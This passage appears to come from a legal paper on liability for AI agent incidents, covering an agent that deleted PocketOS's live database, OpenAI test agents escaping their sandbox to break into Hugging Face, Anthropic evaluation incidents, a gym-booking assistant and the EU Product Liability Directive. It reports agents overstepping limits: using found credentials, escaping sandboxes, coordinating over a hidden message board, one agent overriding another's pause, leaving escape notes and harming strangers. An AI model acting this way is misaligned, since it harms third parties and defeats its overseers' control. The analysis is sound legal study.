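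Both may be partly right. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, most limit where a token works, and only the login system for outside apps limits what the holder may do. A token confined to staging could not have reached the live database. But a token for managing the live product's domains has to work in the live environment, so even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete a volume there. If so, Railway bears more of the blame for the token's power.

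PocketOS would still have to explain why the agent could read the token. A human contractor who finds a master key in a drawer will usually realise it is not for them, but an agent trying to finish a task may use it. A deployer therefore has to consider every password the agent can find, as well as the ones it hands over. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview in which Crane shared his screen, confirms that the token was not kept in a secrets manager, the usual protected store for credentials.

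The best evidence against Railway on the missing delay is its own dashboard, which gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume when the API gave them none. Railway added the delay to the API within days, but American evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove carelessness. The plaintiff can still point to a safeguard that the company already had on another way of performing the same action.

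Railway would argue in its defence that scripts had relied on the API to act immediately. It would also argue, fairly, that the agent did not use the separate connection Railway had built for AI agents, which had a fixed set of tools. But Railway was promoting that connection the day before the deletion, so it could hardly say that it did not expect agents on its platform.

Anysphere would also find it hard to call the deletion unforeseeable. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and shut down programs that were running, despite being told not to run anything. But these events count against PocketOS too, since it could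 have read about the same danger.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules, including one against running destructive git commands (git tracks changes to code) unless the user asked. The rule did not literally cover a request to a cloud host, but the agent later treated it as if it did. A written rule only influences what a model does, whereas a token without deletion rights would have made the deletion impossible. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, concludes from this that the architecture failed and the model did not. That conclusion lets Anthropic off too easily, because the model deleted something when it could have reported the error. To show that Anthropic's carelessness caused this, a plaintiff would need to know how often the model did such things in testing and what Anthropic had done about it.

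### What PocketOS could claim

Crane wrote that he had contacted a lawyer, but no court appears to have considered the case. Railway also recovered the data, which removed most of the losses PocketOS could have sued for. What remained was the cost of the weekend's disruption and any customers it lost.

To recover even that from Anysphere, PocketOS would have to overcome the contract's terms. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". "Suggestions" covers code, outputs and "other functions", which probably includes a command the agent runs. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) traces the clause back to June 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows it still in the version dated 3 September 2026.

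A separate clause covers running code automatically, without a person's approval. A customer who switches this on assumes "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. Crane did not say in his post whether he had switched it on. If he had not, and the agent ran the command anyway, this clause would not protect Anysphere.

Cursor's terms also exclude lost profits and cap Anysphere's total liability to the customer at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If PocketOS had been paying $200 a month, it could recover at most $1,200 under these terms. A company that has negotiated a master agreement with Anysphere is bound by that agreement instead.

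Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups and warns that the service is "not intended to be the sole repository" of what they store. It also makes them liable for all use that results from the access Railway gives them, which seems to include an agent's use of a customer's token. As a small firm, PocketOS may instead have been on the standard terms. Railway's summary of those terms also lists caps on damages.

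Courts usually enforce such clauses between businesses, but in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not rely on them if it had been grossly negligent, meaning recklessly indifferent to its customer's safety. Its dispatcher had ignored alarm signals from a burning skyscraper. Leaving an instant delete command in an API looks more like ordinary carelessness, though a court would be more likely to find gross negligence if the company had already received several complaints about the command.

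PocketOS cannot easily get around the contract by suing for negligence. Under one branch of the economic loss rule, a party to a contract generally has no negligence claim for purely financial loss caused by the other party's careless performance. The reasoning is that the two sides have already agreed who bears the risk, and a negligence claim would undo that agreement.

The rule does not generally protect a company that lies. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court let a helicopter maker sue a supplier for fraud over false certificates for its clutches, although the maker's loss was only financial. PocketOS might therefore do better with a claim about Anysphere's advertising, like the one the Sandy Hook families brought against Remington. Crane quoted Cursor documentation describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. PC Gamer's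 *Here we go again* made a comparison with a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. The claim would be strong if the guardrails did not exist, but weak if they existed and failed this time, because "can stop" is not a promise to stop everything.

Suppose a court did allow a negligence claim, PocketOS had lost $100,000, and the jury put 40% of the fault on PocketOS, 30% on Railway and 30% on Anysphere. PocketOS's own carelessness would reduce its claim to $60,000. The contract's cap would then cut Anysphere's share from $30,000 to $1,200, probably a far larger reduction than Anysphere could get from a good defence on the facts. Fault percentages usually do not apply to a claim for breach of contract, but there the clause about backups has much the same effect for Railway.

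### The car rental companies

The rental companies had done nothing careless, but their position is not much better. They could claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it, as far as its terms allowed. They had no contract with Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic, so the other branch of the economic loss rule would apply, which generally bars negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss.

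The classic American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court refused the company's claim because the dock had damaged somebody else's property and the company had lost only the benefit of a contract. The rental companies depended on PocketOS's database in much the same way. The rule against such claims exists partly because one careless act can cause small financial losses to thousands of people, and no court has found a natural limit on liability for them. The rule also assumes that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. That assumption is less convincing for a three-car rental firm that has never heard of Railway.

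California allows some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let the operator of an airport restaurant sue a contractor for business lost because a renovation took too long, although the contractor's agreement was with the county that owned the building. The work was meant for that restaurant, and the harm to it was easy to foresee. A vendor that built an agent to manage one rental chain's bookings might be in the contractor's position, but Anysphere sells a general coding tool and probably did not know that the rental companies existed.

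A plaintiff might avoid the rule altogether by arguing that deleted data is damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut which wiped a company's computer settings had caused physical damage. Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both judgments interpret the wording of insurance policies, so neither settles the question in tort. Even a court that treated data as property might say that this data belonged to PocketOS, which would leave the rental companies where they started. (EU product liability law now covers some lost data, but not data used for professional purposes.)

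### When somebody is hurt

Physical injury changes most of this. Suppose the database had also recorded that one car had faulty brakes. On Saturday morning the rental staff, who can no longer see the note, hand the car to a family. The brakes fail and a passenger breaks her back. The economic loss rule does not bar her claim, because she has suffered bodily harm. She also never agreed to anyone's terms, and a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. The cap in Cursor's terms applies to what Anysphere owes "to you", the customer.

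She would have difficulty proving that the software companies' carelessness was a proximate cause of the crash. The software companies would argue that the danger of deleting a database is lost records, and that the rental company should not have rented out a car it knew nothing about. A jury might well divide the fault unless it thought the rental company's conduct extraordinary enough to be a superseding cause.

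If she won against Anysphere, Anysphere could try to recover the money from PocketOS. Cursor's terms require the customer to indemnify Anysphere, meaning cover its liability, for claims arising from the customer's misuse of the service or violation of the terms or the law. An agent deleting a database on its own initiative does not look like misuse by PocketOS. Anysphere might argue instead that PocketOS broke the terms by failing to put "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" in place, but that phrase comes from the clause on automatic execution and reads more like a warning to the customer than a promise by the customer. Many courts also refuse to make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract says so clearly.

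An indemnity also protects a company only up to what the company that gave it can pay. If the passenger's damages were $5 million and PocketOS could pay only $200,000, Anysphere would have to pay the rest. Indemnities therefore affect how the companies split the loss, but matter little to the injured person.

### Whether the model is a sound part

Anthropic's best argument against the passenger would probably be the component-parts rule, which protects a company that supplies a sound part for someone else's dangerous product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the supplier is still liable if a defect in the part itself caused the harm, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building the part into the finished product and doing so made the product defective.

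*O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) shows how far the protection can go. (Crane Co., a valve maker, has no connection with Jer Crane.) Patrick O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, but the asbestos dust had come from insulation and replacement parts made by others. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers. It held that a company is generally not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. The manufacturers were not liable merely because they could foresee the use of asbestos with their equipment.

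Anthropic could say that its model only produces text, and that Anysphere turned the model into an agent that runs commands. One could reply that the model, unlike a valve, made the dangerous decision itself. On Crane's account, Claude chose to delete a volume and to use a token it had found. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), the same California court refused to apply the component-parts rule to the claims of a foundry worker who said that fumes and dust from the defendants' metals had damaged his lungs. He was using the metals as the suppliers intended, and the metals themselves had allegedly hurt him. A model that is sold for use in coding agents and destroys data while writing code is closer to the metals than to the valves.

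The maker of a sound part may still have to give a warning. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), another case about asbestos on ships, the US Supreme Court took a view less protective of manufacturers than California's. Under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part that it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to make the combination dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. The decision does not bind state courts. If the rule were applied to Anthropic by analogy, one question would be whether integrators already knew that a model with command-line access can delete things it was not told to delete. By April 2026 Anysphere plainly did, so a general warning from Anthropic would have added little. A warning about how often this particular model did it might have been more useful.

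The component-parts rule does not help a developer that sells the finished agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In such a case Anthropic is both developer and integrator, so it cannot blame a separate integrator such as Anysphere.

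## The Hugging Face intrusion: an agent that does what nobody asked

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents, and nobody there had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face had not chosen to use these agents, unlike PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent that deleted its database.

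### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, and published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company had been measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software to find a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

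The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public models to measure the models' full capabilities. A research model OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to get onto the internet. Agents that should have worked alone also used it to pass discoveries to each other. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, exploited more previously unknown flaws, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

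Most of the agents already had the right answer by then. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the break-in did nothing for their scores.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part.

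OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders handling the problem did not know what the board was. The tests resumed, the agents had a new board by 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

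Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its platform, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the intrusion. OpenAI says that an alert on its own network on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that they linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The difference could affect a jury's view of OpenAI's monitoring, but it matters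 less to Hugging Face's losses because the agents had done the worst of the damage there by 13 July.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that, instead of suing, he asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents did and to commit $100 million.

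### What the states did

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of documents, including all those about the intrusion, earlier unauthorised access by its models, and notes on escaping OpenAI's controls that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself. They also told OpenAI to stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run one safely, and to protect employee whistleblowers.

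The letter did not start a lawsuit, but a request like this can matter a great deal if one follows. A company that expects to be sued and destroys relevant evidence risks sanctions, and a judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable. With AI agents, the records are often the only evidence because nobody saw what happened.

The attorneys general thought that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General then announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two U.S. representatives cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

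California went furthest and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its lawyers argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. They also say OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

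California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. It can win on either without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. It wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The judge would decide what counts as one violation. If each of the 17,000 events counted, which is unlikely, the penalty would be $42.5 million for each defendant. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would still need its own claim to recover its clean-up costs.

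### Anthropic's tests and a gym in Australia

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

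The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models connected, so they did not have to break out of anything.

In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and extracted several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, realised its target was real and stopped.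 By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

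The Australian incident was much smaller. A man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. It found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes far beyond the normal limit. He then asked about moving up a waiting list, and the assistant removed a stranger from it, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). AUSCERT (2026), an Australian computer security organisation, adds that the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and that it could not restore the stranger's place.

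OpenAI and Anthropic were both developer and deployer in their own tests, so neither can blame a customer. In the gym case the roles were separate, with Anthropic as developer, OpenClaw's makers as integrator and the man as user. His goal was innocent, and he never asked for anyone to lose a place. His second request is harder to defend than his first if he already knew how the agent had got him the earlier bookings.

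### Why hacking law misses

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. A victim can also sue the hacker, usually only if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, and the costs of investigating and repairing the damage count towards that threshold. A human hacker who did what OpenAI's agents did would therefore owe Hugging Face for its forensic work. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, thinks the conduct would probably be illegal if a person had done it.

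Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can face liability under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. It is hard to find anyone with the necessary intent. An agent is not a legal person, so what it wrote in its reasoning about stolen logins is evidence of what happened but does not legally count as a guilty mind. OpenAI's staff did intend their models to hack, but only a test target inside the sandbox. The Brineys in *Katko* had pointed their gun at whoever opened the bedroom door, whereas nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

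A plaintiff could point to the warnings from late May and argue that OpenAI knew a break-in was substantially certain, which would count as intent. But OpenAI says the people in charge did not understand the warnings, which sounds like carelessness or, at worst, recklessness. California's 2025 statute would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it does not establish intent.

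The Act also bars civil suits under it for negligent design or manufacture of software. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because its basic offence requires a person who intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage online.

### A financial loss and no duty

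If hacking law requires intent, Hugging Face could try ordinary negligence, but that rarely covers purely financial loss, and most of its costs are of that kind. The car rental companies in the PocketOS case would have faced the same problem. So can victims of fraud. Suppose a company's AI sales agent invents a safety certificate and a customer pays $30,000 for a worthless machine. The tort of deceit requires a person who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If there was no such person at the company, a claim in deceit fails, and a negligence claim probably does too.

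A human fraudster would have had to pay, so the victim is worse off because the company used a machine. Such conduct is plausible. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business test, although its earlier output had described the practice as unethical.

Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would fill the gap by covering AI conduct that would be serious wrongdoing in a person. Judges could look to existing crimes and intentional torts to decide what qualifies. This answers the usual worry about endless claims fairly well, since a fraud or a break-in has identifiable victims. The duty would be harder to apply in borderline cases, such as an agent that exaggerates the mileage of a used car. Whether a human seller who did this committed fraud often depends on what the seller knew, and an agent has no such knowledge.

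Without some change like this, Hugging Face would have to argue that the intruders damaged its property, and it could point to the servers it had to rebuild. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked has a better argument because the model deleted some of its records, but American courts disagree about whether data is property.

The table assumes that the victim gets past this problem, and shows who would probably pay under four theories of liability.

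| Theory | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | OpenAI | Anthropic, perhaps with Irregular | Whoever cannot explain the behaviour |
| Vicarious liability | OpenAI | Anthropic | The user |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | OpenAI, if a court extended the rule | Anthropic, but less likely | Probably nobody |
| Product liability | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Anthropic, if Claude is a product |

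### Inferring carelessness from the behaviour

The classic case of *res ipsa loquitur* is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the English judges let him sue, partly because the shopkeeper was better placed to explain. Product liability law has a similar rule for cases such as a new car's steering failing on the way home from the showroom.

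Ramakrishnan's version for AI models would apply when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. The injured person could then take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes a similar point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. When a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without studying the software.

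Hugging Face would hardly need the rule, because OpenAI has published so much. OpenAI says its monitors for the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its usual public set-up can make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same tests. A court might exclude evidence of the monitor improvements, which OpenAI made with hindsight, for the same reason as Railway's repair to its API. But many American courts admit a company's investigation of what went wrong.

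The rule would help more against a company that said nothing. It would also give developers less reason to keep poor records, since a victim could reach a jury without the records. It can't help people who never learn that an agent was in their systems. Two of Anthropic's victims found out only because Anthropic went looking, which is a reason to worry about any rule that discourages companies from looking.

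One objection is that a model, unlike a barrel, will sometimes misbehave however careful its developer is. In Anthropic's simulated rerun of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If the best available models misbehave this often under pressure, misbehaviour is weak evidence that their maker was careless.

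But a developer can be careless about the testing as well as the model. OpenAI knew that its agents would be trying to hack and had switched off the protections, so safety depended entirely on containing the test. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the logs live, might have prevented its incidents. A developer that took good care can show the jury what it did, and only the developer has the evidence to do so.

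The gym case is harder because the person who lost a place would know that something had gone wrong but not whether to blame Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers or the user who wanted the class. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses involved, leaving each to explain their conduct. A court could do the same here, but that would be hard on the user, who is the least able to explain because he probably does not know why the agent did it. The surgical team in *Ybarra* had also worked together in one hospital, while Anthropic may never have heard of this user or his gym.

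### The agent as an employee

Lior has proposed extending vicarious liability from employees to AI systems, and the legal scholar Pinchas Huberman has developed a theory of how it could cover harm caused by autonomous machines. This approach is attractive because a court could hold OpenAI liable without the victim having to prove that anyone there was careless.

English judges worked out the limits of an employer's liability in cases about coachmen. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), Baron Parke said that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant has gone off "on a frolic of his own". Yao has applied the master-servant analogy to AI agents.

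Under this test, Anthropic would be liable for all four of its incidents, because by its own account the models pursued only the exercises they had been given, so their departures were detours. The gym member would also be liable, because his agent was on his business when it removed the stranger.

OpenAI's case is less clear. The agents started out looking for the answers to their tests, but some drifted into gathering access and information for the group, and one wrote that it had diverged from its original task. A human employee who did this might be on a frolic, meaning outside the scope of employment, so the employer would not be liable. Applying that rule to AI agents would be perverse, because the company would escape liability just when its agent was most out of control.

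There are two decent answers to the frolic defense. Employers escape liability for an employee's frolic partly because the employee has a private life and can be sued for what happens in it. An agent has no private life and no money, so there is little reason to treat anything it does as a frolic. American courts have also loosened the test for human employees. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship at night opened the valves of the dry dock it was resting in, and the dock partly sank. His act did not serve the Coast Guard, but the court still held the government liable because damage by sailors returning to their ship was a characteristic risk of its activity. An agent acting outside the test is likewise a characteristic risk of testing its hacking ability.

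A more serious difficulty is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. If the agent cannot have the intent required for fraud or hacking, there may be nothing for OpenAI to be vicariously liable for. Judges could get around this by asking whether a person who behaved as the agent did would have committed a tort. That test is easiest to apply to conduct like breaking into a server. For mistakes, judges would need a standard for carelessness. It isn't obvious, for example, whether an agent is careless if it misses a tumour that a good radiologist would spot but finds three that the radiologist would miss.

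Vicarious liability also puts the whole loss on whoever counts as the employer. In the gym case, that seems to be the man who wanted to go to a fitness class, and he could not retrain or inspect the model. The argument that whoever benefits from an agent should bear its risks is fair for a business with insurance but much weaker for a private individual. Lior herself thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models when their choices contribute to the harm.

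Australian judges would probably not reach the question, because in *Bird v DP* (2024) the High Court of Australia limited vicarious liability to actual employment and refused to extend it to relationships that merely resemble employment. Legislators would have to create vicarious liability for AI agents.

### Testing as a dangerous activity

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010) imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI systems meets this standard. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want, so a serious risk remains however careful the developer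 is.

The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence for him in one respect. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Very few companies run tests like these, so they are not in common usage. But the Restatement rule is about physical harm, and the intrusion caused none. A court would have to extend the rule to cover Hugging Face's bills. The rule would apply more naturally if agents had escaped and shut down a hospital's ventilators.

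Anthropic would have a stronger defence. Richard Posner, the critic of the spring-gun rule, wrote the leading opinion against extending strict liability in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. He held that negligence law is enough if ordinary care would have prevented the leak. Anthropic says its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which means ordinary care would have prevented them.

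Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. A strict liability claim would almost certainly fail in the gym case, because asking an agent to make a booking is becoming as ordinary as using a search engine. Australia no longer has a separate rule of strict liability for dangerous things, because its High Court absorbed it into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994).

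Making developers pay for every accident in testing might also lead them to test less, and the public benefits when companies find out what a model can do before releasing it. Weil's side can reply that developers would have to pay for accidents after release too, and probably much more, so they would still want to know what they were releasing. That reply depends on strict liability covering both, because a rule that applied only to testing would do harm by discouraging tests.

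Weil is mainly concerned with accidents so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to prevent such accidents, so he would let courts award punitive damages for smaller ones that reveal the same danger, even when nobody was malicious or reckless. Suppose that each test has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-100 chance of a small break-in. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million per test. To make the developer bear that cost through small break-ins alone, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each break-in.

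Nobody knows the first probability to within several orders of magnitude, and the award changes in proportion to it. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If Hugging Face's losses were $5 million, this ratio would normally limit the punitive award to about $45 million. Legislators could get closer to Weil's aim by requiring developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund.

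### Where there is no sale

Product liability helps Hugging Face least, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model to anyone. Anthropic does sell Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but it was running its own copies without the safeguards that customers get. The package software whose flaws let the agents out did come from a commercial supplier, but it would be odd if Hugging Face's best product claim were against that supplier.

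This apparent loophole for the most dangerous models, which companies keep to themselves, is less alarming if negligence law covers the harm they cause. When a car maker's engineer hits a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian is expected to show that the company was careless to test it there, but not that the prototype was a defective product. The same question of carelessness applies to OpenAI.

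In the gym case there was a supply, since the user reached Claude through a paid or at least a public service. A claim against Anthropic would still have to overcome the doubt over whether software is a product and the argument that Claude was a sound component in someone else's agent. OpenClaw's makers could argue that they gave their code away and are not in the business of selling anything. Australian consumer law counts computer software as goods, which removes the doubt about software. But it compensates mainly for injury and damage to certain kinds of property, so the person who missed the class would get nothing. If the agent had removed somebody from a waiting list for heart surgery and the delay had worsened their condition, there would be an injury to claim for.

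## The EU Product Liability Directive and its American counterparts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, a point that remains in doubt in the American cases. A person hurt by a defective AI agent can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. American legislators have done less. California has taken one defence away from AI companies, and members of Congress have proposed three federal measures that would create new grounds for suing, but none is law.

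A directive binds governments, and each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, but it is unclear how many states will finish on time. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't invoke the directive against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for being late. Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive.

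### Which companies count as manufacturers

Suppose the boiler accident happens in Lyon in 2028. The integrator, as the assistant's manufacturer, is liable if the assistant is defective, even if the flaw is in the model. The developer, as the manufacturer of a component, is also liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. If both are liable, the sister can collect the whole sum from either one, even if the other is bankrupt. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. Whoever pays can then try to recover part of the sum from the other.

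The directive covers software whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It does not treat information as a product, so the publisher of an e-book containing a dangerous recipe is not liable under these rules. A developer might argue that a model's weights are only a file of numbers, and therefore information. That argument looks weak for an agent, since the legislators had in mind software that causes damage when it runs, and the assistant overheated the water by running. It is stronger for a chatbot whose bad advice somebody chose to follow.

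The directive does not normally make the landlord liable. The sister would have to sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. But a deployer can count as a manufacturer in two ways.

One way to become a manufacturer under the Directive is to develop an AI agent for one's own use. The first business use is enough to make the developer liable, even without a sale. A hospital that builds its own scheduling agent is therefore liable for it as a seller would be. This closes much of the gap that American product liability leaves for models that companies keep in-house, although a company that was only testing a model would probably argue that it had not yet put it into service.

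The other is to modify an existing agent substantially. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change counts as substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or worsens an existing one. A property firm that buys an assistant for reading meters and retrains it to run boilers almost certainly meets both conditions. A landlord who turns off the approval step with a switch that the integrator supplied probably doesn't, because the integrator should have foreseen that customers would use the switch. The integrator is therefore in a weaker position than the machine maker in *Robinson*, whose customer had to cut a hole in the safety gate.

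An agent that keeps learning can also modify itself substantially, at which point it counts as a new product. So an assistant that went on sale in 2025 could come under the new rules if it had changed enough by 2028.

Many developers are American, and a judgment against a company with no European assets may be hard to enforce. The directive therefore lets an injured person sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU as well. A company that sells access to its AI over the internet may have no importer, but it may have a representative, because the EU's AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. Courts will have to decide whether a representative appointed to handle paperwork under that Act is also liable for injuries.

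| Party | When the directive makes it liable | Its most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The assistant is defective, whichever part is at fault | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Developer, model on its own servers | The model is defective and made the assistant defective | The defect came from the integrator's design or instructions |
| Developer, weights published as open source with no commercial activity | Never | None needed |
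| Deployer | It built the agent, or substantially modified it and put it into service | The damage came from a part it had not modified |
| EU importer or representative of a foreign maker | The foreign maker's product is defective | Mostly those open to the maker |

### Models that anyone can download

The exemption for published models applies only to free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. A university group that posts a model's weights for anyone to use and change is not liable under the directive. An integrator that builds the weights into a commercial product is liable for any defect in them, so the sister can still sue the integrator.

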